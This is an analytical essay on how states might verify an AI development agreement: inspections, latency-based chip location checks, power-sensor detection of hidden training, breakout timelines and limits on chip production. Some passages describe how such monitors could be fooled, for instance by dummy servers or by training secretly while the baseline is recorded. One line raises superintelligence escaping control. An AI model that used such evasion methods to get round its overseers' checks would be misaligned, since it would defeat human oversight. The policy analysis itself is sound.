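Barnett and Scher propose a ban on putting datacenters in bunkers or submarines, and would like states to agree to it before anyone has built one there. A promise to build datacenters away from cities is the easiest to check, since anyone can see on a map whether a datacenter is near a city. But it would do little about existing datacenters, the largest of which is in Memphis.

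Hendrycks and colleagues refer to the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty when they discuss inspections. The treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory at short notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. China never joined. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, which ended flights over both countries, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Flights over datacenters would add little to satellite images because both show only the outside of the building, so inspectors would have to go inside.

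None of these promises would keep a project vulnerable to hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which would let a rival stop a project without breaking in. Barnett and Scher ask what a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. A switch that required a secret key would be harder for terrorists to exploit than an unrepaired security flaw. But a rival could also use the switch in a war over something else, when the same datacenter might be running banks and hospitals. The owner could disconnect the switch, though that would give the rival a clear warning.

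### How far the checks have come

Inspectors could start work now. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspections as an established and highly effective method, though an intrusive one that takes a lot of labour. Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and they check *n* at random, the chance that they notice is

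$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. At Colossus 2, that 1% would be about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

The inspectors have to pick the chips themselves and check that they work. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, the smugglers had already shipped the real servers and set up dummies with copied labels and serial numbers to show inspectors. One of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

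Stricter inspections are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the highest level of assurance, which includes destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. Using several servers can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Avellar and Grunewald class the method as new to export enforcement but think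 governments could introduce it within about a year. The checks don't work while chips are switched off in a warehouse.

China might not accept such checks on American-designed chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. A program that had learned only from a recording of permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about three false alarms a second, but a real training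 run would set off thousands of sensors together, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. If the operator secretly trains a model while the permitted work is being recorded, however, the program can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

This kind of sensor distinguishes training from inference, but AI copies doing research in a recursion would look much like copies answering customers, so inspectors would have to know what the copies were working on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record all traffic into and out of a cluster for later checking, in a way both sides could trust.

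Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system examine code and commands at the site and report only whether the owner is building a forbidden model. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". It addresses a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control generally: inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal secrets the other side could exploit. The owner can erase an AI inspector's memory, so it would not retain trade secrets as a human inspector would. However, the owner would worry that the AI was leaking secrets, and the rival would worry that the owner had tampered with it.

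Governments' most relevant experience comes from export controls. The United States already inspects some foreign sites that hold American chips, and it requires certain approved datacenters to keep inventories and report twice a year. The responsible agency is short of money and staff, and the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully solve this. These checks are one-sided. Admitting Chinese inspectors to a datacenter in Texas would be a far bigger step, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not settle how the two countries would check each other. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect states to adopt verification quickly without a strong reason.

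### Who would gain by cheating

The United States could break out of an agreement faster than China. A leading training run needs roughly 840,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 3% of the American total but a sixth of China's. If both countries kept the chips they have, the United States could start a forbidden run at its declared sites by changing only the software, so China would probably insist on equal numbers. Unequal ratios are difficult to sustain. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and Japan renounced it in 1934.

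China would find it easier to cheat slowly. It has hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that sellers' records don't show as being in the country, and its press and company employees are less likely to expose a secret site. The United States would therefore want the right to visit places China had not declared, while China would want frequent inspections of the declared American sites.

Inspections have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. If the forbidden run takes 100 days, and the rival needs 30 days to decide what to do and 30 to carry out an attack, inspectors have to come at least every 40 days. A recursion that started from an existing model might leave less time.

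A limit on the number of sites would also disrupt an industry that is spreading out. With a limit of five, each of the five leading American developers could have one training site, and the government would have to tell Google to stop training at all but one of its dozen or so sites. The remaining datacenters could still serve users, but inspectors would have to make sure that they were not training a model together. Inspectors could prevent ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps by capping the links between sites at less than about three terabits per second. Preventing low-communication training would require a cap about 2,000 times lower, and inspectors would need to distinguish model updates from the other data a datacenter sends.

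Datacenters abroad would further complicate an agreement. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* barred both sides from placing their missile defences in other countries. A similar rule for AI would affect OpenAI's plans in the United Arab Emirates. Inspectors would also need permission from the host governments. It would help that five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, since a government could bind them by law. But declaring sites would also expose them to Russia and every other state outside the agreement.

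### Whether threats can win inspections

Abecassis argues in a MIRI essay that MAIM is circular because states would need inspections to make their threats credible, but the threats are meant to secure those inspections. The only way out he sees is for a state to threaten things not clearly connected to dangerous AI, and perhaps not connected to AI at all, until its rival lets inspectors in. States have good reason to resist such blackmail, and he thinks the threatening state would have to examine anything it learned this way very carefully.

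Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with spying and small early attacks, which each state can carry out alone, and later develop into verification. States reluctant to cooperate may come to prefer inspections to further attacks.

I think the circle is easier to break than Abecassis suggests, because a refusal to admit inspectors is visible. A government could threaten any very large datacenter that stayed closed to inspectors, without knowing what was running inside. But it would have to be willing to attack a project that might be harmless, and its rival would have to believe that admitting inspectors would end the threat. In November 2002 Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors under threat of war. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States still invaded four months later. Iraq was also much weaker than the United States, whereas the United States and China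 could each answer a threat with one of their own.

Attacks can also end inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. Those attacks were far more violent than the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind for the early stages, but a hacked company might react similarly, by fixing the flaw and telling outsiders less. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it. Otherwise, a small attack meant as a warning could look like ordinary hostile hacking.

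Governments could start without an attack, by declaring the datacenters that satellites have already found. This would disclose very little and give inspectors a list to work from. It would not reveal a recursion, but each government would learn whether the other's declarations matched its own intelligence.

### Drawing the line at chips

Abecassis would avoid much of the problem by moving the red line to an earlier stage, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. Both are easier for outsiders to observe than a recursion. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could also dismantle datacenters and chip plants to lengthen breakout time, as navies scrapped battleships under the Washington treaty.

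The table shows how long a leading run of about 5×10²⁷ operations would take with fewer chips. The last column gives the time needed to reach the same ability two years later, if the required computation keeps halving every eight months.

| H100-equivalents available | Time needed now | Time needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 840,000 | 100 days | 12 days |
| 84,000 | 2.7 years | 4 months |
| 8,400 | 27 years | 3.4 years |

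With a tenth of the chips, a visit every two years would be enough at first. But better algorithms would cancel out that tenfold cut in about 27 months, so states would have to keep cutting the number of chips or restrict research as well. The ABM Treaty scheduled a review every five years, and in that time the computation needed for a given ability would fall about 180-fold.

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement therefore sets very low limits. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's, and requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be monitored. Sixteen H100s would need nearly three years to reach the banned amount. Of the eight proposals compared, three others set limits between ten and a thousand times higher, and only MIRI's would gather the chips into monitored facilities. With limits this low, the main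 difficulty would be finding small hidden sites.

Such an agreement would cost far more than MAIM. Taking nine-tenths of the world's AI chips out of use would idle roughly a trillion dollars of equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop only the most dangerous projects and let ordinary AI development continue. Abecassis would prevent all advanced AI for a time, and accepts that this would delay some of its benefits. His approach makes most sense to people who think any state's superintelligence would probably escape control.

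An agreement might also come too late. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout could be quick even with few chips. States might then have to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones. A model fits on a few storage drives, so a government could keep a copy that others would be unlikely to find.

Chip production is easier to monitor than chips already in use. Inspectors would mainly have to watch the chipmaker TSMC, the lithography supplier ASML and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret plant for frontier chips infeasible for now. A limit on production would not cover the roughly 36 million H100-equivalents that already exist, so those would have to be monitored too. Since most of TSMC's leading factories are in Taiwan, a threat to sabotage production would target the place where the United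 States and China are most likely to go to war.
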